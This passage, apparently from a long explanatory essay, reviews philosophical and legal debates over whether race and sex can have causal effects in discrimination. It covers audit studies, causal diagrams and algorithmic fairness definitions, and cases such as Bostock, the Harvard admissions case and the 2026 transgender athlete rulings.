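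She developed the objection with Lily Hu, a philosopher at Yale. In *What Is Perceived When Race Is Perceived and Why It Matters* (2024), they accept for the sake of argument that disparate treatment is the effect of perceived race, and ask what people perceive when they perceive race. They cite experiments in which people were more likely to see a push as violent when the person pushing was Black, and to classify someone in low-status clothes as Black. Other studies found that Black-sounding names prompt beliefs about income and criminal record. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann infer that people interpret everything else about a person through the lens of race.

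Their main example is a prosecutor deciding whether to file charges. In the usual notation, the average effect of perceived race is

$$E[Y(b, x) - Y(w, x)]$$

where $Y$ is the charging decision, $b$ and $w$ stand for perceiving the arrestee as Black or white, and $x$ is the rest of the file, such as "no prior arrests". Hu and Kohler-Hausmann object to using the same $x$ on both sides. A prosecutor who believes that police arrest Black people more often may find a Black arrestee's clean record surprising and a white arrestee's unremarkable. They therefore replace $x$ with $bx$ in one term and $wx$ in the other, for a Black person's clean record and a white person's clean record. The place of arrest raises the same problem. If both files give Brownsville, a poor and largely Black part of Brooklyn, the prosecutor expects to find the Black arrestee there but not the white one.

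If beliefs about criminal record are part of perceiving race, researchers who control for criminal record remove part of the effect they set out to measure. They may have a good reason to remove it, for example that prosecutors are entitled to consider a person's record. But that reason is a view about fairness, and Hu and Kohler-Hausmann want researchers to state and defend it.

They apply this to a 2022 study by Johann Gaebler and colleagues, who found that prosecutors in one jurisdiction charged Black and white arrestees with similar case files at similar rates. Gaebler and colleagues took this as evidence that perceived race had little effect on charging, while noting that their measure left out discrimination at earlier stages such as arrest. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann reply that the earlier stages cannot be set aside so easily, because past arrests helped create the beliefs prosecutors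 now bring to a file.

A 2022 article by Kohler-Hausmann reported that prosecutors charged white misdemeanor arrestees more often than Black arrestees who had been arrested on the same charges and had the same number of prior arrests. On the standard view, this is evidence of discrimination against white people. But if police arrest Black people more readily, three prior arrests may indicate less wrongdoing by a Black defendant than by a white one, and a prosecutor who allows for that may be acting fairly. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann say that one cannot tell from the numbers which description is right.

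Hu and Kohler-Hausmann are most convincing when they argue that researchers must justify their controls. It is less clear how far a prosecutor's racial assumptions persist after the prosecutor has read a full and detailed case file. The experiments they cite show that race can influence people's judgements, but not how much it influences charging decisions. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann agree that what people perceive can be studied empirically.

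### Weinberger's signals

The philosopher Naftali Weinberger defends audits differently in *Signal Manipulation and the Causal Analysis of Racial Discrimination* (2023), arguing that the résumé study changes a signal of race rather than race itself or a part of race. The experimenter gives the signal the value it would normally have if the person belonged to the other category, then observes the response. Bertrand and Mullainathan chose their names from birth records and then surveyed people about them. They dropped Maurice and Jerome, which were disproportionately African-American names, because respondents did not perceive them that way, which made them poor signals.

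Weinberger compares race to the authenticity of a painting. A genuine painting sells for far more than a near-perfect forgery, and the value of authenticity is a social construct. Nobody can turn a forgery into an original to test the effect on price, but a dealer could list an original as a forgery, and bids would fall. The test works even though authenticity is more than a label. Similarly, an experimenter can test for the effects of race by changing its signs, even if race is socially constructed and more than those signs.

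This reply has force against the Royals example. If an islander who is not a Royal puts on a cape and others step aside, that is good evidence that islanders treat Royals differently. Weinberger concedes that the test cannot explain what Royals are or why deferring to them is wrong. But a claim of racial discrimination is weaker if a person of another race would have received the same treatment, and Weinberger does not see how courts could do without that comparison.

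The résumé study shows where the two sides still disagree. Weinberger says the study is evidence of racial discrimination if the names differ only in what they convey about race. The studies that Hu and Kohler-Hausmann cite suggest that Black-sounding names also convey low income. Interpreting the résumé study therefore requires deciding whether the association with low income is a flaw in the signal or part of what it means to be seen as Black. Weinberger accepts that sociological and moral considerations help determine what counts as a signal for race. This concedes much to Kohler-Hausmann, though not her case against counterfactual tests.

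### Leavitt's 2026 reply

Sen and Wasow (2016), in *Race as a 'Bundle of Sticks'*, treated race as a collection of elements, such as name, neighbourhood and dialect, some of which researchers can vary one at a time. Kohler-Hausmann objected that changing one element might change what the whole category means. In the most direct recent challenge, *Which Effect of Race?*, Leavitt (2026) argues that both sides wrongly assume an effect of race must hold everything else equal.

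Leavitt returns to the prosecutor. A race effect compares the response to a Black arrestee's file with the response to a white arrestee's file:

$$y(1, v) - y(0, v')$$

Here 1 means Black, 0 means white, and $v$ and $v'$ are the other contents of the two files. The all-else-equal effect requires $v$ and $v'$ to be the same. But a researcher can also give each file the contents typical of files for that racial group, which gives what Leavitt calls a within-race effect. Both effects are causal because both compare what the same prosecutor would do with two different files. The same experiment can estimate both effects if it randomly assigns files to prosecutors and includes every relevant kind of file.

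The choice can greatly change the size of the effect. Suppose prosecutors ignore race and charge 80 per cent of people with a prior record and 40 per cent of people without one. The all-else-equal effect is zero. But if 70 per cent of Black arrestees and 30 per cent of white arrestees have a record, prosecutors would charge 68 per cent of the Black arrestees and 52 per cent of the white ones, so the within-race effect is 16 percentage points.

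If Leavitt is right, constructivists can still accept causal effects of race, contrary to the 2019 article. The reply depends on separating membership of a race, which Leavitt bases on actual or presumed descent, from the traits that tend to go with it, so a white person arrested in Brownsville is unusual but still white. Kohler-Hausmann could answer that presumed descent matters only because of the social practices around it, but that would not rule out comparing the two files.

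Her other main claim still holds, because a court would have to decide whether zero or 16 points is the measure of discrimination. The 16-point figure comes from prosecutors who pay no attention to race, and most lawyers would call that disparate impact. Leavitt agrees that moral considerations can properly guide which effect a researcher chooses to estimate, but holds that they have no role in the estimation itself.

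Whether candidates' other traits are held equal changes results in real data too. Leavitt reanalysed an experiment on whether Hispanic voters favour Hispanic candidates. The effect of a candidate's ethnicity was indistinguishable from zero when the other traits were equal. When those traits varied with ethnicity, Hispanic voters preferred Hispanic candidates.

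## The argument applied to machine learning and to Supreme Court cases

People who build predictive software also have to decide whether to hold other traits equal. A court might use such software to estimate a defendant's risk of rearrest while on bail, based on age, job, prior convictions and other traits. Researchers in algorithmic fairness, a branch of computer science, try to define mathematically what it means for such software to treat groups equally. By 2020 they had many competing definitions, but Kohler-Hausmann and Lily Hu objected that hardly anyone had asked what a racial group or a sex is.

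### From statistical definitions to causal diagrams

The first definitions of algorithmic fairness were statistical, so anyone could check whether a tool met them by comparing its predictions with outcomes. One of them, calibration, requires people with the same score to have the same rearrest rate, whatever their group. Another requires equal false positive rates, which means that among people who are not rearrested, the tool must label the same share of each group as high-risk.

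These two definitions can conflict. Suppose that in each of two groups, 60 per cent of the people the tool labels high-risk are rearrested and 20 per cent of everyone else are, so the tool is calibrated. If it labels half of the first group and a fifth of the second as high-risk, its false positive rate is 33 per cent in the first group and 11 per cent in the second. Theorists have proved that, except in special cases, no tool can meet both definitions when the groups' overall rearrest rates differ.

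Statistics can also leave it unclear which comparison to make. In the 1970s the University of California, Berkeley, accepted 44 per cent of the men who applied for graduate study and 35 per cent of the women. The gap vanished within individual departments, where women sometimes did slightly better. The overall gap arose because women applied more often to departments with few places for each applicant. Both sets of figures are correct, but they seem to support opposite answers about whether Berkeley discriminated.

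The computer scientist Judea Pearl deals with this by drawing a causal diagram of how the figures arose. In his diagram of the Berkeley case, arrows run from sex to department choice, from department choice to admission, and directly from sex to admission. With $S$ for sex, $D$ for department and $A$ for admission, the diagram amounts to two equations:

$$D = f(S), \qquad A = g(S, D)$$

Here $f$ describes how men and women choose departments, and $g$ describes how the university responds to an applicant's sex and department. To find the direct effect of sex in the maths department, the analyst imagines that everyone applies to maths and calculates

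$$g(\text{female}, \text{maths}) - g(\text{male}, \text{maths})$$

The indirect effect is whatever sex does to admission by way of department choice. Pearl treats the direct effect as intentional discrimination.

Other researchers developed path-specific definitions of fairness. Under these, the designer decides which paths from sex to the outcome are unfair and makes sure that sex does not affect the tool's output through them. Someone who thinks schools push girls away from maths might count the path through department choice as unfair too.

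### Modularity and the Catholic Church

These methods all assume modularity. In the Berkeley example, this means an analyst can change $f$, such as by having men and women apply to maths at the same rate, while $g$ stays the same. Without that assumption, the analyst cannot separate the direct effect from the indirect one.

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020), in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, argue that modularity fails for sex. More men than women apply to maths, and people associate maths with men. In their view, facts like these are part of what being a man or a woman means in our society, rather than separate effects of a bodily trait. If the pattern of applications changed, the social meaning of "woman" and "maths" would change too, and we would have no reason to expect $g$ to stay the same.

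They explain the point with religion. Suppose someone draws a diagram in which being Catholic causes people to attend Sunday Mass, believe in papal infallibility and baptise their infants. Modularity lets the analyst suppose that every Catholic attends a Saturday synagogue service instead, while "Catholic" keeps its present meaning and still causes infant baptism. But the Mass and the papacy help to make Catholicism the religion it is. Individual Catholics can depart from them without making them any less a part of Catholicism. Clara, one of the Catholics they invent, rejects the pope and has not been to Mass since she was six.

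How much this matters depends on what the diagram is for. A researcher predicting admissions in a world where women and men apply to maths equally cannot safely assume that committees would still react to applicants as they do now. But a researcher asking whether a committee treated this year's female applicants worse needs $g$ to stay the same only for this year. Pearl could also add time to the diagram, so that this year's applications shape next year's attitudes, which would make the link between men and maths an ordinary causal one.

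Hu and Kohler-Hausmann also make a moral argument, which these replies do not address. An admissions officer who rejects people with attached earlobes is merely unfair, like the employer in the 2019 article who rejects people with freckles. But if schools also steered people with attached earlobes towards the humanities and away from maths, rejecting them would look much more like sex discrimination. So the "indirect" paths are a large part of why the "direct" one is a special kind of wrong.

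Designers who block only the unfair paths may therefore still be right to do so, but they cannot justify the choice by saying that the direct path carries sex itself and the other paths carry only its effects. A designer who leaves the department path open has to argue that a university may hold the choice of a crowded department against a woman, given how women come to make that choice.

As an alternative, Hu and Kohler-Hausmann propose constitutive diagrams, which would show the practices and beliefs that make up a category, much as a diagram of a water molecule shows what water consists of rather than a sequence of stages. Analysts could use one to ask how the meaning of "woman" would change if one of those practices or beliefs changed, and then debate which uses of the category are wrong. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann do not work out such a diagram for sex, and they accept that a moral theory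 would also be needed. Their argument gives an engineer about to release a bail tool good reason to doubt the current tests, but no replacement for them.

### Causal abstraction

In *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction*, Mossé, Schechtman and colleagues (2025) try to keep a causal test for discrimination while accepting that race is socially constructed. They think the problem comes from putting race and the things that make it up in the same causal diagram, and they propose using two diagrams.

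Their example is a bird trained to peck at anything red. In a detailed model, the causes of pecking are shades such as crimson, scarlet and cyan. In a simpler one, they are red and blue. A rule called an alignment connects the two models by assigning crimson and scarlet to red, and cyan to blue. Nobody can change an object from red to blue without also changing its shade, so a single model containing both color and shade would violate modularity, but two separate models can each be modular.

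The simpler model is a proper abstraction only if it is causally consistent with the detailed one. An analyst who changes crimson to cyan in the detailed model and then translates the result into the simpler one must get the same answer as an analyst who translates first and then changes red to blue. The bird example passes this test because the bird pecks at every shade of red and at no shade of blue.

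For discrimination, race goes in the simple model, and ancestry, appearance, name, schooling and so on go in the detailed one. The résumé experiment then measures an effect of race if

$$P(C \mid do(R_1)) - P(C \mid do(R_2)) = P(C \mid do(r_1)) - P(C \mid do(r_2))$$

where $C$ is a callback, $R_1$ and $R_2$ are two races, $r_1$ and $r_2$ are résumés that differ only in the name, and $do$ means that the analyst sets the value instead of just observing it.

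This answers the formal objection, because race can be a cause even if names and schools are part of it. The alignment also makes explicit what the analyst thinks race consists of, which is much of what Hu and Kohler-Hausmann wanted from a constitutive diagram. It also makes sense of the audit in which a man and a woman both wear skirts. In a single diagram, holding the skirt constant implies that clothing is no part of gender, an odd assumption for someone studying gendered dress codes. With two levels, the researcher can treat clothing as part of gender and still compare men in skirts with women in skirts.

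It is less clear whether race behaves like the colour red. Mossé and colleagues point out that changing "Harvard" to "Howard", a historically Black university, also changes the applicant's likely race, and may affect callbacks differently from changing "Greg" to "Jamal". Suppose changing the name lowers callbacks by three percentage points and changing the university lowers them by eight. There is then no single effect of race to report until someone decides how to weight the two, and Mossé and colleagues agree that this decision is partly moral. They also leave open whether any alignment for race would be even roughly consistent across settings.

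Finally, Mossé and colleagues distinguish two causal questions, using a child called Oona who is not allowed to watch *Game of Thrones*. The first is whether she could watch it if she were an adult, and the second is whether she could watch it if society had different norms about childhood. They suggest that critics who call discrimination constitutive may be asking the second kind of question, which is still causal. That is a fair reply to the claim that causal models have no place in the subject. But they largely agree with Kohler-Hausmann's central claim that a causal difference alone cannot show that someone has discriminated.

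### But-for cause in *Bostock*

American judges use a simpler causal test. A factor is a but-for cause of an outcome if the outcome would not have happened without it. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act bans firing people "because of" sex and does not mention sexual orientation. In *Bostock v. Clayton County* (2020), the Supreme Court applied the but-for test to employers who had fired workers for being gay or transgender.

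Justice Neil Gorsuch, writing for the majority, told courts to change one thing at a time and see whether the outcome changes. Bostock was a man attracted to men. If only his sex were changed, he would be a woman attracted to men, whom the county would presumably have kept. Gorsuch concluded that the county had fired him because of his sex. Justice Samuel Alito, dissenting, held same-sex attraction constant instead. He therefore compared Bostock with a woman attracted to women, whom the county would presumably have fired as well, so in his comparison sex made no difference.

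Dembroff and Kohler-Hausmann (2022), in *Supreme Confusion About Causality at the Supreme Court*, argue that a judge cannot determine which comparison to use from either the statute or the nature of causation. To choose one, the judge must already know what counts as sex discrimination, which is what the test was supposed to establish.

They contrast this with tort law, from which the Court borrowed the test. Suppose a driver doing 65 miles an hour in a 25 zone hits a child. Whether the speed caused the injury depends on what the driver would have done instead. At 70 the car would still have hit the child, and at 25 it might have stopped. Courts choose 25 because that was the driver's legal duty. Courts therefore identify the wrongful act before asking whether it caused the harm.

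Dembroff and Kohler-Hausmann want discrimination law to follow the same order. A court would first ask whether the employer's act relied on or reinforced harmful social meanings attached to a status such as sex, or the low position that usually goes with it. It would ask only afterward whether the act caused the plaintiff to lose the job. In *Bostock*, a court could reason that firing a man for loving men enforces a rule about how men should behave.

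The comparison with tort law is convincing, but the proposal shifts the disagreement to which social meanings are harmful. Alito would probably not have given the answer the two of them want, whereas the but-for test won the votes of two conservative justices.

Katie Eyer, a law professor, sees this kind of appeal as a strength. Krishnamurthi (2022), in *Not the Standard You're Looking For*, sets out Eyer's defence of the test before disputing it. Eyer thinks that courts have confused treating someone worse because of sex with intending to discriminate, and have created technical barriers for plaintiffs. She thinks a plain factual test could clear up the confusion and would suit judges who try to follow the ordinary meaning of a statute's words. In answer to Alito, she argues that sexual orientation is a superfluous category because it is just a combination of a person's sex and the sex of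 the people who attract them. A judge should therefore change the person's sex while keeping the sex of the people who attract them the same.

Krishnamurthi replies that one could equally call the second superfluous, since a person's sex and orientation together determine it. He adds that the test fails to cover people it ought to protect. If an employer fires a bisexual man for being bisexual, changing his sex produces a bisexual woman, whom the employer would also have fired. This example is a serious problem for Eyer, because few people who think Title VII protects gay workers would want it to exclude bisexual ones, and swapping the employee's sex cannot justify including them.

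### The Harvard admissions case

The definition of discrimination was also at issue in *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard*, in which opponents of affirmative action challenged the university's use of race. While the case was on appeal, Kohler-Hausmann (2020), in *What's the Point of Parity?*, criticised the plaintiffs' statistical standard. It required that

$$P(A=1 \mid X=x, G=b) = P(A=1 \mid X=x, G=w)$$

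where $A=1$ means admission, $X$ is the set of credentials the university values, and $b$ and $w$ are two racial groups. In other words, applicants with the same credentials should have the same chance of admission whatever their race. Harvard's expert and the trial judge largely accepted this standard and argued about whether the data met it. Kohler-Hausmann thought they should have disputed the standard itself, because it takes no account of the inequalities that make race matter. She also noticed that the list of credentials could not include anything that only one group could have, such as having overcome anti-Black racism. Otherwise a university could bring race back in as a credential.

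In 2023 the Supreme Court ruled against Harvard but allowed universities to consider what applicants write about how race has affected their lives, as long as they treat each applicant as an individual and not on the basis of race. In 2024 Kohler-Hausmann argued that the ruling did not make clear what it banned. For example, an admissions officer may give a Black applicant credit for the courage she showed in facing racism. If exposure to racism is part of what it is to be Black in America, it is hard to say whether the officer has rewarded courage or race. A judge who thinks of race as ancestry or skin colour would find it easier to separate the two, but would still have to decide how much an essay may count.

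### The 2026 cases on transgender athletes

West Virginia and Idaho barred transgender girls and women from female school and college teams, and two athletes sued. Under the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection, a law that classifies people by sex must be "substantially related" to an important government aim. The states said their aims were safety and fair competition.

In February 2026, before the decision, Kohler-Hausmann and Sugarman argued on SCOTUSblog, a website about the Supreme Court, that both sides were relying on the same chart and that it could not settle the case. The chart compares the athletic ability of people with XY and XX chromosomes. The XY group is higher on average, but the two groups overlap. The states pointed to the averages, and the athletes replied that transgender girls who received early medical treatment fall in the overlap.

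Each argument would prove too much. If falling in the overlap were enough to qualify for girls' teams, schools would also have to admit weak or slow boys. If a difference in averages were enough to justify separation, and boys turned out to be better at maths on average for biological reasons, schools could separate maths classes by chromosome. Kohler-Hausmann and Sugarman also ask why nobody proposed sorting athletes directly by ability. They think the disagreement is really about what role sex should have in sport, and they predicted that the Court would declare a winner without coherent reasons.

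On 30 June 2026, in *West Virginia v. B. P. J.*, six justices upheld both laws. Justice Brett Kavanaugh wrote that a sex classification has to fit the state's aims only in general, so states need not make exceptions for particular athletes. He added that the result would be the same even if some transgender girls had no physical advantage. All nine justices rejected the separate claim under Title IX, the federal law against sex discrimination in education. Gorsuch wrote in a concurrence that he did not think this contradicted *Bostock*, because everyone in that case had agreed that firing someone because of sex is discrimination, whereas the rules under Title IX expressly allow separate teams.

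The prediction was partly right. The majority did not need to settle the scientific dispute, which supports the claim that biology alone could not decide the case. Kavanaugh distinguished sport from ordinary jobs and schooling by pointing to physical differences, but the difference in the imaginary maths class is biological too. His view that girls should have their own chance to make a team and win does distinguish sport from that class. He defended this value judgement at length and made it fairly openly. His rule that a general fit is enough is also coherent, even if one thinks it gives legislatures too much freedom.

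Kavanaugh's opinion is weaker where it says that even if the laws did classify people by transgender status, they would survive for the reasons he had already given. Michael Dorf, a law professor who contributed to a brief in the case, objects to this step on his blog, Dorf on Law. He argues in *The BPJ Majority Adopts the Bostock Dissenters' Methodology* (2026) that those reasons concern males in general and do not show that excluding transgender athletes in particular makes sport safer or fairer.

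Dorf and the three dissenting justices would have sent the equal protection claim back for a trial on the facts. Justice Sonia Sotomayor noted that the athlete in the West Virginia case, B.P.J., had never gone through male puberty, and that her middle school's cross-country team took every girl who tried out. A trial could have established whether B.P.J. had an advantage over other girls. The judge would still have had to decide how large an advantage is unfair, given that some girls are much taller and stronger than others.
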